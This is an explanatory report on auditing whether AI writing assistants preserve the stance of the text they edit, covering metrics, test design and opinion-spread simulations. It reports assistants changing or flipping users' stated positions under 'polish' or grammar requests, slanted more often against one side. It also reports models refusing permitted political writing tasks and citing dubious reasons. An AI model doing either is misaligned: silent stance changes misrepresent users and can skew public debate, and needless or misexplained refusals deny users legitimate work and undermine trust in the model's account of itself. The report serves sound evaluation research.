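# Measuring Whether AI Writing Assistants Preserve the Stance of the Text They Edit

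## What it means for an edit to keep a writer's stance

AI writing assistants correct, shorten or rewrite text that a person has already drafted. Most now run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, and people use them through chatbots or through buttons in email programs, word processors and social networks. Someone who asks for a polished draft usually wants the same opinion in better prose. For a single short post, reading the two versions side by side is mostly enough to check whether the opinion has changed. But showing whether an assistant habitually softens opinions or pulls them toward one side would take thousands of edits, too many to compare this way, and even careful readers can disagree about what a political sentence commits its writer to. Checking systematically requires a definition of what an edit should preserve and methods for detecting when an edit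 has changed it.

The question became pressing in 2026 because so many people were using AI to edit their writing, some of them on platforms where they argue about politics. More than a billion people use LLMs each week, according to figures cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026). Writing tasks, including editing, made up over 40% of ChatGPT's work-related use in the year to June 2025, according to *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien et al., 2026). LinkedIn offered a feature for improving users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*). Several research groups published audits of AI editing in 2026, and in July *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt et al., 2026) pointed out that the EU's AI Act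 and Digital Services Act do not directly address such editing.

### Stance and its parts

A text's stance is the position it takes toward a stated target, which can be a proposition, a policy or a person. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, describes stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. For example, one writer says, "Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, but I still think we should do it." If the target is the proposition "the minimum wage should rise", this writer's answer is yes.

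That answer has a polarity, which is for, against or neutral, and an intensity, which is how strongly the writer holds it. "We must raise the minimum wage now" and "On balance I would raise the minimum wage" share a polarity but differ in intensity. *Agreement Prediction of Arguments in Cyber Argumentation for Detecting Stance Polarity* (Sirrianni, Liu and Adams, 2020) combines the two in one number. Students debating online rated each of their own posts from −1 to +1, where the sign gave the polarity and the size gave the intensity. According to the paper, keywords such as "agree" often reveal polarity, whereas the difference between strong and weak opposition tends to lie in subtle word choices. Editing assistants change word choices, so intensity is probably easier to change by accident than polarity.

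An edit keeps the writer's stance when its polarity and intensity both stay the same. A change in either between the original and the edited text is stance drift. A flip is drift that turns a stance for the target into one against it, or the reverse.

A text's stance can be judged only toward a specified target, a requirement that *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) states explicitly. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet saying that the pregnant are "more than walking incubators" and have rights too. The tweet is in favor of the target "legalization of abortion" but against the target "pro-life movement".

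Mohammad and colleagues also distinguish between a neutral stance and no evident stance. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" is evidence that the writer is neutral, but a tweet with no clue to the writer's view of her is not, and the researchers told their annotators not to treat the two alike. Annotators chose "neutral" for under 1% of the tweets, so the researchers later merged the two labels. The distinction is relevant to edited text because an assistant that replaces an opinion with a balanced sentence gives the writer a new position, whereas deleting the opinion leaves the writer without one.

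### What can change while the stance stays put

An edit can alter a good deal besides stance. Each rewording below changes mainly one property of the minimum-wage sentence.

| What changes | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|
| Polarity | Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, and I don't think we should do it. |
| Intensity | Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, but we absolutely must do it. |
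| Sentiment (emotional tone) | Sadly, raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, but I still think we should do it. |
| Factual content | Raising the minimum wage will probably push up some prices, but I still think we should do it. |
| Certainty about the facts | Raising the minimum wage will certainly cost some jobs, but I still think we should do it. |
| Framing (what the wording brings forward) | Raising the minimum wage will probably put some people out of work, but I still think we should do it. |
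| Personal voice | Yeah, raising the minimum wage'll probably cost some jobs, but I still think we should do it. |

Researchers have mistaken sentiment for stance more often than any other property. Social scientists long measured opinion with sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative in feeling. Burnham gives the counterexample "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but takes a negative stance toward Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance but no emotional cue, and could come from an enthusiast or from someone resigned to the least bad option. Conversely, *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) discusses a post that uses fearful, negative language to support a pro-gun position, warning that a firearm ban will kill innocent citizens. An assistant that turns an angry petition into a courteous one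 therefore changes its sentiment but may leave the demand intact.

Certainty is harder to separate from stance, partly because some linguists treat a speaker's confidence in a claim as a kind of stance. Separating them is still useful for judging edits. In the example, "probably" qualifies a forecast about jobs, and a person can be unsure of the forecast and still firmly favor the policy.

The separation is least clear for framing. Daffara and colleagues give the example of news reports on the killing of women, where writing "dead" instead of "murdered" obscures who was responsible. They also list hedges and passive constructions among the signals that convey an ideological position without openly evaluating anything. So an edit can preserve every explicit claim and still change the position readers infer.

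Voice is what makes a text recognizably one person's. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), an analysis of AI-revised personal narratives, tracks style through 13 markers, including vocabulary richness and signs of informal register. It also uses the phrase "narrative stance", but for how narrators position themselves toward their own experience rather than for a position on a proposition. Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce a student essay that likened self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. Asked to expand the passage, an LLM dropped the film and wrote of "futuristic fiction". The student might well resent losing the joke, but its removal doesn't change the opinion. The same edit also added a remark about the technology's "complex dual potential", which does begin to affect the opinion.

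### One sentence, five edits

Suppose the writer of the minimum-wage sentence asks an assistant to polish it, and consider five things that might come back:

- (a) "Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs – but I still think we should do it."
- (b) "Raising the minimum wage will cost jobs, but I still think we should do it."
- (c) "I think we should raise the minimum wage."
- (d) "There are good arguments on both sides of raising the minimum wage."
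- (e) "Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, so I don't think we should do it."

Edit (a) changes only punctuation, and an instrument that reports drift here is simply wrong.

Edit (b) removes "probably" and "some". The writer still supports the policy, so polarity toward "the minimum wage should rise" doesn't change. But the writer now predicts job losses without hedging, and an opponent could quote the sentence as an admission. The edit has made the writer more committed to a different target, "a higher minimum wage costs jobs". An audit that looks only at the policy target will correctly record no flip, but it will miss this change, which the writer may care about a great deal.

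Edit (c) removes the concession. Polarity is again unchanged, and the effect on intensity is debatable. Unqualified support looks stronger than qualified support, but a writer who admits a cost and still backs the policy may seem more resolute than one who mentions no cost. I doubt that definitions can settle this, so it has to be tested with readers.

Edit (d) replaces support with neutrality, so the stance drifts but does not flip. Edit (e) flips the stance, even though it repeats the original's forecast word for word and keeps far more of the original's wording than (d) does. The amount of rewriting is therefore a poor guide to the amount of drift.

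Liu and colleagues sort such changes into five patterns, using a scale from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". Edit (d) is moderation to neutral, and edit (e) is flipping. Edit (c) is polarization if the original is rated "Agree" and the edit "Agree strongly"; the reverse change would be moderation. The fifth pattern, deviation from neutrality, applies only when the original is neutral. Edit (b) may fit none of the five, since its clearest change is to the facts.

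A request to "polish" permits (a), since copyeditors' norms, as Abdulhai and colleagues describe them, call for small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice. An assistant could defend (b) and (c) as tightening, since writing guides often tell people to cut hedges, but here the hedge and the concession are part of the content, and a careful human editor would ask before deleting them. No ordinary sense of "polish" includes (d) or (e). Other requests permit more: "make it sound confident" might cover (b), and "make it balanced" might cover (d). It is therefore best to detect drift separately from deciding whether the request permitted it. Edit (d) is drift even if the user asked for it, but whether it is a fault depends on the request.

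Real edits tend to mix these changes. In another essay that Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The researchers gave a Claude Haiku model the draft, an expert's comments and a request for grammar edits. The model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's premise. It also dropped "perhaps" and made the conclusion hold only until the country can introduce the cars efficiently.

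### Intended, worded and perceived stance

Judging whether an edit changed a text's stance requires first deciding which of three stances to compare. The intended stance is the position the writer says they hold and meant to express. The stance of the wording is the position it supports on a plain reading, whatever the writer had in mind. The perceived stance is the position readers attribute to the writer from the text alone. The three usually agree.

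Sarcastic writers mean something different from what their words literally say. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to submit their own sarcastic tweets, explain them, and restate them plainly. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The words are praise, but the user explained that the author had berated them there for supposedly lying about a flight to Singapore, and the plain restatement was angry. Readers who don't know the context have to guess. When three outside readers labeled each tweet in a test set as sarcastic or not, their majority labels matched the writers' own with an F-score of only 0.616, where 1 means a perfect match. An assistant that polished this tweet into a gracious thank-you note would keep its literal meaning but make the intended meaning even harder to recognize.

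Even without irony, a text can rely on shared background to convey a stance it doesn't state. Burnham notes that "come and take it" expresses support for gun ownership among American conservatives, though the phrase doesn't mention guns. An edit that tries to clarify it for a general audience could easily lose the stance.

Ordinary political posts also raise this problem. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared people's survey answers with the stance that expert annotators read in their tweets. Lockdowns were an especially difficult topic. Many parents who supported lockdowns as a health measure tweeted that homeschooling exhausted them, and that complaint does not reveal their view of lockdowns. The researchers do not treat the survey answers as the truth either, because people change their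 minds between a survey and a tweet, survey questions may capture something slightly different from what a tweet expresses, and respondents make mistakes. A writer's own report is the best evidence of their intended stance, but it still contains measurement error.

AI editing can create the same gap between writers and readers. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that writers can approve an AI-assisted paragraph as a fair account of their opinion while readers see a more extreme opinion in it. Edit (c) could have this effect if the writer accepts it anyway, since they do support the raise, and readers who never see the concession take them for a campaigner.

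The right standard depends on the complaint. If the worry is that an assistant misrepresents its user, intention matters most, but only the writer can supply it, and researchers working with large collections of text can seldom ask the writers. If the worry is public debate, perception matters, so Röttger and colleagues define distortion by what readers perceive instead of by changes in the text. Wording is the convenient standard for automatic tools because it is available for any pair of texts, but it still depends partly on readers. Burnham, following common practice in language research, defines what a text implies as what a human reading it would infer is most likely true, so tools that learn from labels of that kind learn from readers' judgments.

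### The instruments

Researchers have five main ways to compare an original with its edit. A natural language inference (NLI) model labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, where entailment means that a person who reads the first text would infer that the second is most likely true. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can compute how close the two versions are. A stance classifier labels each version separately with a stance toward the given target. An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher prompts to label the stances or to decide whether the edit preserved them. Human raters make the same judgments. Writers report the stance they intended, and readers report the stance they perceive.

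## Turning stance preservation into numbers

An audit of thousands of edits has to be summarized in a few numbers, and the choice of measure can decide which assistant looks better. In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how well summarization systems kept the political leaning of news articles, using a classifier that labels text as left, center or right. They recorded how often a summary's label matched the article's and how far apart the two labels were on average. On the XSUM news collection, their own system had the most matches, at 54.75%. A Llama 2 model that they had told to preserve the stance matched less often (51.54%), but its average distance was smaller (0.30 against 0.33). A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could favor either system. Researchers should therefore write down their target, scale, main measure and thresholds before they collect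 any edits.

### Four measures for a set of edits

Suppose an instrument gives every text a score from 0 (against the target) to 1 (for it), with 0.5 as neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues use this scale. If x is the original's score and y is the edited text's score, four measures cover most purposes:

- The flip rate by original side is the share of texts for the target (x above 0.5) whose edits come out against it (y below 0.5), and, as a separate figure, the share of texts against the target whose edits come out for it.
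- The mean signed shift is the average of y − x.
- The mean absolute shift is the average of |y − x|, which ignores direction.
- The share outside tolerance is the proportion of edits for which |y − x| exceeds a limit stated in advance, such as 0.10.

Writers who fear misrepresentation care most about flips and edits outside tolerance, because those concern individual texts. A regulator who suspects an assistant favors one side needs the mean signed shift and the two flip rates.

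The flip rates have to stay separate because pooling them can hide a slant. When a Gemma model polished posts about feminism, classifiers built by Tsirtsis and colleagues detected flips in 61% of the posts against it and 0.4% of those in favor. A pooled rate of about 31% would hide that nearly all the flips went in one direction.

Flip rates also depend heavily on changes near the middle of the scale. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, while a much larger change from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. Researchers can reduce this problem by treating a band around 0.5 as neutral and counting only edits that cross the whole band.

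Researchers also need to decide whether to include flipped texts in the average shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude them from their main analysis, reasoning that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their views, and repeat the analysis with the flips included. The average without flips estimates what might reach the public, but it describes what the assistant does less well than the average that includes them.

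A sensible minimum for the tolerance is the instrument's noise. Researchers can estimate this by scoring harmless edits, such as those that change only punctuation, and measuring how much the scores vary. A smaller tolerance would mostly flag measurement error.

### How an average of zero can hide large changes

The scores below are invented. They describe six posts about the minimum wage, three against raising it and three for.

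| Post | Original score | Edited score | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The mean signed shift is zero because shifts in opposite directions cancel, but the mean absolute shift is 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. Four of the six posts moved by more than 0.10, and one post on each side switched sides. The average distance from neutral fell from 0.30 to 0.12, so the assistant moved posts toward the middle on average. An assistant that pushed both sides outward could also have a mean signed shift of zero, so the change in distance from neutral is worth reporting as well.

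Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in real data too. Liu, Feng and colleagues compared news articles with the reference summaries that researchers use as models of good summarizing. In the CNN/DM collection, the classifier placed 33.8% of the summaries to the left of their articles and 23.2% to the right. If a move between neighboring labels counts as one step and a move from one end to the other counts as two, the summaries moved 0.85 steps on average, but the net movement was only 0.24 steps to the left. In XSUM, much less of the movement canceled. The summaries moved 1.04 steps on average, and the net movement was 0.76 steps to the right. Some of this movement may be classifier error, since a short summary gives the classifier less text than a full article.

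Medical researchers face the same problem when they check whether two instruments agree. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* describes their usual solution, the Bland–Altman plot. It shows the difference between two measurements against their average, with lines at the mean difference and at two standard deviations on either side. For the six posts, the outer lines would lie at about −0.64 and +0.64, clearly too far apart to indicate agreement. According to the guide, the mean difference is also not meaningful when the differences change with the size of the measurement. This is likely with stance scores, because an assistant can treat supporters and opponents differently. Plotting each edit's shift against the original score shows this most directly.

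### The transition matrix

Scores between 0 and 1 suit software that outputs a probability. Human raters and LLM judges more often choose from a short list of labels, which are naturally summarized in a table showing where each original stance ended up. *Stance Drift* (Liu et al.) uses five labels, which gives a five-by-five transition matrix. The entry in row i and column j, written T<sub>ij</sub>, is the probability that a text with original stance i has stance j after editing, so each row adds up to 1.

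| Original stance | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | preserved | moderation | moderation to neutral | flipping | flipping |
| Agree | polarization | preserved | moderation to neutral | flipping | flipping |
| Neutral | deviation from neutrality | deviation from neutrality | preserved | deviation from neutrality | deviation from neutrality |
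| Disagree | flipping | flipping | moderation to neutral | preserved | polarization |
| Disagree strongly | flipping | flipping | moderation to neutral | moderation | preserved |

The column headings are the stances measured after the edit. Every cell off the diagonal belongs to exactly one of the five drift patterns, so together the patterns account for all the drift. Filling in the matrix requires the versions of each text from before and after the edit. Abdulhai and colleagues found nearly 70% more neutral essays among heavy LLM users, which resembles moderation to neutral, but their result can't fill in the matrix because they compared essays by different people.

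The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal:

SPR = (T<sub>00</sub> + T<sub>11</sub> + T<sub>22</sub> + T<sub>33</sub> + T<sub>44</sub>) / 5

Here 0 stands for "Agree strongly" and 4 for "Disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues compute the rate for each proposition and then average over propositions. A rate of 1 means the edits preserved every stance, and choosing labels at random would give a rate of 0.2.

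*Stance Drift* assigned the original stance by telling a model which position to argue. In an audit of edits, the original stance has to come from the writer or from someone's reading of the text, and either can be wrong. If two independent readings are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on only 81% or 82% of texts even when no stance has changed, so an assistant that preserved every stance could still have a measured preservation rate of 0.82.

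The five labels also don't cover a text that no longer takes any evident position. A sixth column for such texts would separate deleted opinions from neutral ones.

The simple average also gives each original stance equal weight, whatever its share of real texts. Suppose an assistant preserves 95% of strong stances, 40% of moderate ones and 70% of neutral ones. Its preservation rate is 68%. On a forum where 80% of posts are strong, 15% moderate and 5% neutral, it would preserve about 86% of stances. On one with 20% strong, 60% moderate and 20% neutral, it would preserve 57%. Equal weights are convenient for comparing assistants, but an estimate for a particular platform needs to weight each stance by its share of that platform's texts.

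### Partial credit for small changes

The preservation rate depends only on the diagonal, so an "Agree" that becomes "Agree strongly" lowers it as much as an "Agree" that becomes "Disagree strongly". In *Stance Drift*, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same rate (0.686 and 0.683), although flips make up 0.5% of all outcomes for one model and 6.9% for the other.

One remedy is to give partial credit according to distance. With five labels, a result that lands |i − j| steps away can earn

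credit = 1 − |i − j| / 4

so that an exact match earns 1, a neighboring label 0.75 and a move from one end of the scale to the other 0. Multiplying each T<sub>ij</sub> by its credit, adding up each row and averaging the five rows gives a distance-weighted preservation score. Imagine one assistant that turns 30% of "Agree" texts into "Agree strongly", and another that turns 30% of them into "Disagree strongly". Both preserve 70% of that row exactly. Their distance-weighted scores for the row are 0.925 and 0.775.

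This formula assumes that all steps are equally large, but ordered labels show only which of two stances is stronger, not by how much. In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) object to the same assumption in mean absolute error and in weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement. Plain accuracy avoids the assumption by ignoring the order. Accepting any label within one step, like the tolerance described earlier, uses the order but gives a near miss the same credit as an exact match.

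Because the steps are equal, changing "Agree strongly" to "Neutral" counts as much as changing "Agree" to "Disagree" (two steps each), even though only the second change reverses the writer's position.

Amigó and colleagues propose deriving the distances between labels from the data, so that two labels are close if few items fall between them. In their example of conference reviewing, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are far apart when most ratings are at or near "undecided", because those two labels are then nearly the extremes in use. They are close when most reviewers give firm verdicts. This is reasonable for grading papers but risky for politics. On a polarized forum where almost every post is strong, few posts lie between "Agree" and "Disagree", so the method would treat a reversal between them as a small error.

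A fixed scale with an extra penalty for crossing neutral seems safer, provided researchers choose the penalty before seeing the results. They should also publish the full matrix. As Liu and colleagues point out, a score under any other weighting is a weighted sum of the same entries, so readers who disagree with the weights can use their own.

### Summarizing an editor with a straight line

With numerical scores, a line can describe how the edit depends on the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues write it as

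f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

where x is the original score and f(x) is the expected score of the edit. The number v is the point toward which edits pull, and a text that starts there stays there. The number m measures compression: after editing, any two texts are m times as far apart as before. Subtracting x gives the shift, (1 − m)(v − x), so texts far from v move the most.

If m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, a text at 0.2 moves to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and a text at 0.9 moves to 0.86. The gap between them shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56. Both sides move toward v, but opponents of the target move further because v lies on the supporters' side. Under this rule, only the mildest opponents, with scores between 0.45 and 0.5, can flip.

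Researchers estimate the line by regressing the edited scores on the original scores. The slope is m, and v is the intercept divided by 1 − m. This division makes v unreliable when m is close to 1. With an intercept of 0.02, for example, v is 0.40 if the slope is 0.95 but 0.67 if the slope is 0.97.

Noise is a more serious danger, because random error in the original scores flattens the regression line. If the variance of that error is a quarter of the variance of the true stances, and the error is unrelated to the error in the edited scores, an assistant that preserves every stance will appear to have m = 0.8. The apparent v will then equal the average original score, which is a useful warning sign.

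Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same line to study repeated rewriting in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed texts through chains of 50 LLM rewrites and tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They call 1 − m the strength of an "attractor" and v its position. Attractors were stronger when the instruction was to continue a text than when it was to rephrase one, which suggests that looser editing requests may also allow more drift. They did not measure stance, but the same calculation can be applied to it. If every pass follows the line above, a text that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.30, 0.38, 0.44, 0.495 and 0.54, so a text written to oppose the target would end up on the supporting side after the fifth pass.

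An editor that polarizes texts has a slope m above 1. With m = 1.2 and v = 0.5, a text at 0.7 moves to 0.74 and a text at 0.3 moves to 0.26, but a text at 0.95 would move to 1.04, which is off the scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that m lies between 0 and 1. This simplifies the mathematics but also rules out polarization, which occurs in practice. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Researchers should therefore estimate m from the data without restricting its range, and plot the individual edits in case no straight line fits.

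### Why small shifts might matter

With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, a neutral text moves from 0.50 to 0.54. Few readers would notice one such shift, but the shifts could add up if the same assistant edits the posts of many people who read one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread.

In the model, each person starts with an innate opinion that never changes, and holds a current opinion that does. In every round, the new current opinion is a weighted average:

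new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen in others' posts

The weight λ is the person's stubbornness, though some authors use λ for the opposite, susceptibility to others, as in *Opinion Dynamics (2025)*, a survey of such models. Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI editor between writing and reading, so when a neighbor holds opinion x, others see f(x).

Let everyone start at 0.5 with stubbornness 0.3, and let the editor polish every post. The calculation then runs as follows:

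1. The posts shift at once by 0.04, to 0.54.
2. After reading them, each person holds 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.528.
3. The editor now starts from 0.528, so the next posts score about 0.562 and opinions rise to about 0.544.
4. Opinions settle where another round changes nothing, at x = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.8x + 0.14), which gives x ≈ 0.564.

In the model, the editor's one-step shift of 0.04 becomes a lasting shift of about 0.064 in people's opinions. This is a simulated result, not an effect observed in any population. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the real effect would take a large user study on an online platform.

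The long-run shift equals the one-step shift multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), which here is about 1.6. The formula holds when everyone is equally stubborn and each person gives as much influence as they receive. If stubbornness (λ) is 0.5, the factor falls to 0.83, so opinions move less in the long run than the first edited posts did. As stubbornness nears zero, the factor approaches 5 and everyone drifts to 0.7, the point toward which the editor pulls posts.

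In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the line with curves fitted to real edits and let only 60% of users adopt the assistant. For abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-step shift, depending on how stubborn the simulated users were and how many leaned each way at the start. The researchers used a real network and real edits, but they still assumed a rule for how people change their minds.

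With a tolerance of 0.10, the editor in this example would exceed the limit only on posts that start below 0.2. An audit that reported only the share of posts outside tolerance could therefore pass the editor on most posts and miss its consistent shift in one direction, which the mean signed shift would show.

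## Choosing the texts, the editing requests and the human comparison

The choice of texts can determine whether an assistant looks biased. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had a Gemma model improve posts about Donald Trump, about 8% of the posts on each side flipped to the opposite stance, so an audit limited to Trump would have found little sign of a slant. When the same model turned arguments about the death penalty into posts, 22% of the arguments in favor came out against it, but only 0.3% of those against came out in favor. The wording of the request also matters, and so does the standard of comparison, because even a careful human editor changes something.

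### Which texts to include

Topics should reflect what people ask assistants to write about, without favoring the concerns of one political side. Röttger and colleagues took issues from real conversations with AI models and turned them into 100 propositions, of which as many clearly fit the views of the British left as clearly fit those of the British right.

Each topic then needs texts on both sides, with several strengths of opinion. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance changed hesitant writing the most. Readers rated how confident the writers sounded on a 100-point scale. With AI assistance, ratings rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence and by 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Part of that gap may be regression to the mean, since a paragraph that happened to get low ratings would tend to score higher the next time even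 without AI. Still, a test set of confident texts could miss much of the effect.

Neutral and ambivalent texts are easy to leave out because they are hard to label. Tsirtsis and colleagues sampled only posts that were labeled for or against the target and that their classifiers had labeled correctly. This made the starting scores more trustworthy, but the results don't show whether assistants invent opinions for neutral writers, or how they treat posts whose stance is hard to read. Some of the remaining posts were still ambivalent. One Twitter user joked nervously that they had been asked so often about becoming a vicar that they were scared it might happen. In a Gemma model's version, the writer was "half-convinced it's my destiny" and asked for prayers, and the score for support of atheism fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

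Length changes how drift happens. In a tweet, one altered word can reverse the message, whereas in a 500-word essay an assistant can soften the conclusion and leave nearly everything else alone. Dialect probably matters as well. In *Voice Under Revision*, models turned contractions into full forms and informal phrasing into standard prose, so a text in a nonstandard dialect may give them more to "correct" and more chances to change the meaning. The main studies offer little evidence on this because Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers living in the United States for their writing experiment, and Röttger and colleagues recruited only British adults. Testers should get dialect texts from people who speak the dialect, since a model's imitation may contain only the features that models already handle well.

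Even with equal numbers of texts on each side, differences in tone or length can skew the comparison. If posts against feminism are ruder than posts supporting it, a model that only tones down rudeness could appear to favor feminism. Mirrored pairs address this. The mirror of "Raising the minimum wage will probably cost some jobs, but I still think we should do it" could be "Raising the minimum wage will probably help some families, but I still think we shouldn't do it." Both have a hedged forecast, a concession and a verdict. If an assistant repeatedly keeps the concession on one side and deletes it on the other, length and tone can't explain the difference.

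No pair is perfectly symmetrical, because readers may find one forecast more believable than the other. Testers can ask readers from both political sides to rate the strength of each text, then discard badly matched pairs. Mirrored pairs also tend to sound artificial, so they should only supplement real writing.

### Old collections and fresh writing

Researchers can download thousands of political texts that already have stance labels. If the texts predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a person almost certainly wrote them. But models' training data may include them. *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL* (2024) raises this concern about the 2016 tweets that Tsirtsis and colleagues later used, because a model that had memorized the labels would seem better at detecting stance than it is.

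In an audit of editing, memorized labels are probably a bigger problem for an LLM judge than for the assistant, because they don't help the assistant much in producing a new text. A judge that has memorized the labels could do well on the old tweets and badly on new ones, so its accuracy needs checking on text it can't have seen. Another weakness of old collections is that their labels usually record what annotators perceived, and the writers are no longer available to say what they meant.

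Collecting new writing solves both problems but costs more. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 people to rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, list at least two reasons, and write a paragraph of at least 100 words. The writers saw an AI version only after they had done all three. A writer who reads the edit first might adjust their stated opinion to match it.

Paid writers may not care about an assigned topic, though, and some may secretly use AI. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate the importance of their issue, and the median rating was 65 out of 100. Their main results held when they excluded writers who reported little knowledge, interest or confidence. Abdulhai and colleagues warned participants in the group without AI that they would lose their payment if they used it.

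A sensible compromise is to base the main results on new texts that the researchers keep private until the audit is over, and to add an old collection so that others can compare results.

### Varying the request

A change that is reasonable when someone asks for an engaging post can be a serious error when they ask for a grammar check. Testing several requests on the same texts shows how much of the drift depends on the request.

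| Request | Example wording | Changes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | "Revise this essay for grammar." | Spelling, punctuation and grammatical errors |
| Minimal edit | "Fix errors and unclear phrases. Leave everything else alone." | The above, plus phrases that are hard to follow |
| Polish | "Write a more polished version of the following post." | Word choice and flow |
| Make engaging | "Make the following post more engaging." | Tone, and arguably some intensity |
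| Expand | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft." | New detail that supports the writer's position |

The grammar and expansion wordings come from Abdulhai and colleagues, and the polishing and engagement wordings from Tsirtsis and colleagues.

Each type of request needs several phrasings, because small differences in wording can matter. When Röttger and colleagues gave models a writer's full paragraph, asking them to "improve" it changed readers' perceptions by an average of 6.0 points across 20 scales, compared with 4.8 when the request was to "rewrite" it. When the models worked from bullet points, the average change was 10.2.

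Every request is also worth testing with and without an instruction to preserve the writer's position, since many users won't think to add one. Such instructions have had mixed results. In *Voice Under Revision*, asking models to keep the author's voice made the stylistic changes 32% smaller but did not change their direction. Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, but it did not significantly reduce how much more extreme the writers seemed.

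The same request can also produce a different edit each time. Tsirtsis and colleagues used three phrasings and generated five edits of each post with each phrasing, for a total of 15 edits per post. Repeats are most useful for catching rare errors. If an assistant flips a particular text one time in 20, testing one edit will miss the flip 95% of the time, testing five will miss it 77% of the time, and testing 15 will miss it 46% of the time. But 15 edits of one post can't replace edits of 15 different posts, and researchers have to treat edits of the same text as related in their analysis.

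### Testing the product people use

Most large audits send texts to a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software submit thousands of requests. Ordinary users reach the model through a product such as a chatbot. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health advice, explains that a chatbot may use hidden instructions and memories of earlier conversations, a setup that outsiders can't fully reproduce through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that chat products can include moderation filters, and that companies often update models without announcing it. Test results from the API may therefore not hold for chat products, as the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states.

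A product's instructions can also directly affect the political slant of its output. X, the social network, published the instructions behind its "Explain this post" feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run them on posts about abortion. The AI model, Grok, produced context that agreed with the post more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in the instructions. The feature explains posts instead of editing them, but a line of hidden instructions could plausibly slant the edits from an editing button in the same way. Testing the model without those instructions would miss that slant.

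Testing a product by hand is slow, so a practical approach is to run the full set of texts through the API and a random subset through the product. Testers should use new accounts with memory turned off, then repeat some texts with memory on, and record the date and any version number. If the API and product results differ, the product results are the ones that describe users' experience. A product feature may not remain available for testing. Tsirtsis and colleagues imitated LinkedIn's post-improvement feature with their own instructions, and because LinkedIn has withdrawn the feature, outsiders can no longer check how close the imitation was.

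### Refusals and rejected edits

Assistants sometimes refuse to edit a text. In tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, refusal rates ranged from 0.07% to 8.89%, depending on the model and the task. The researchers identified refusals by asking another model whether each response could itself be a social media post. This test was useful because it excluded apologies to the user but kept moralizing posts, which still count as edits. The researchers attributed the refusals to offensive content in the originals and removed them from the analysis.

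Refusals can also depend on the topic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reproduces examples from older models, in which Llama 2 declined to draft a tweet for legal abortion and Claude 3 Haiku declined to write an email promoting atheism. The tweet request was in slang, so a tester would need to try the same request in standard English, and an anti-abortion counterpart, to find out what triggered the refusal. The reason a model gives may be unreliable. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that refused even to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues. Some, particularly GPT-4.1, cited the length of the text, and the researchers considered some of the stated reasons dubious. Testers should therefore log the stated reason, try again with a shorter text if the model cites length, and report refusal rates separately for each side of an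 issue.

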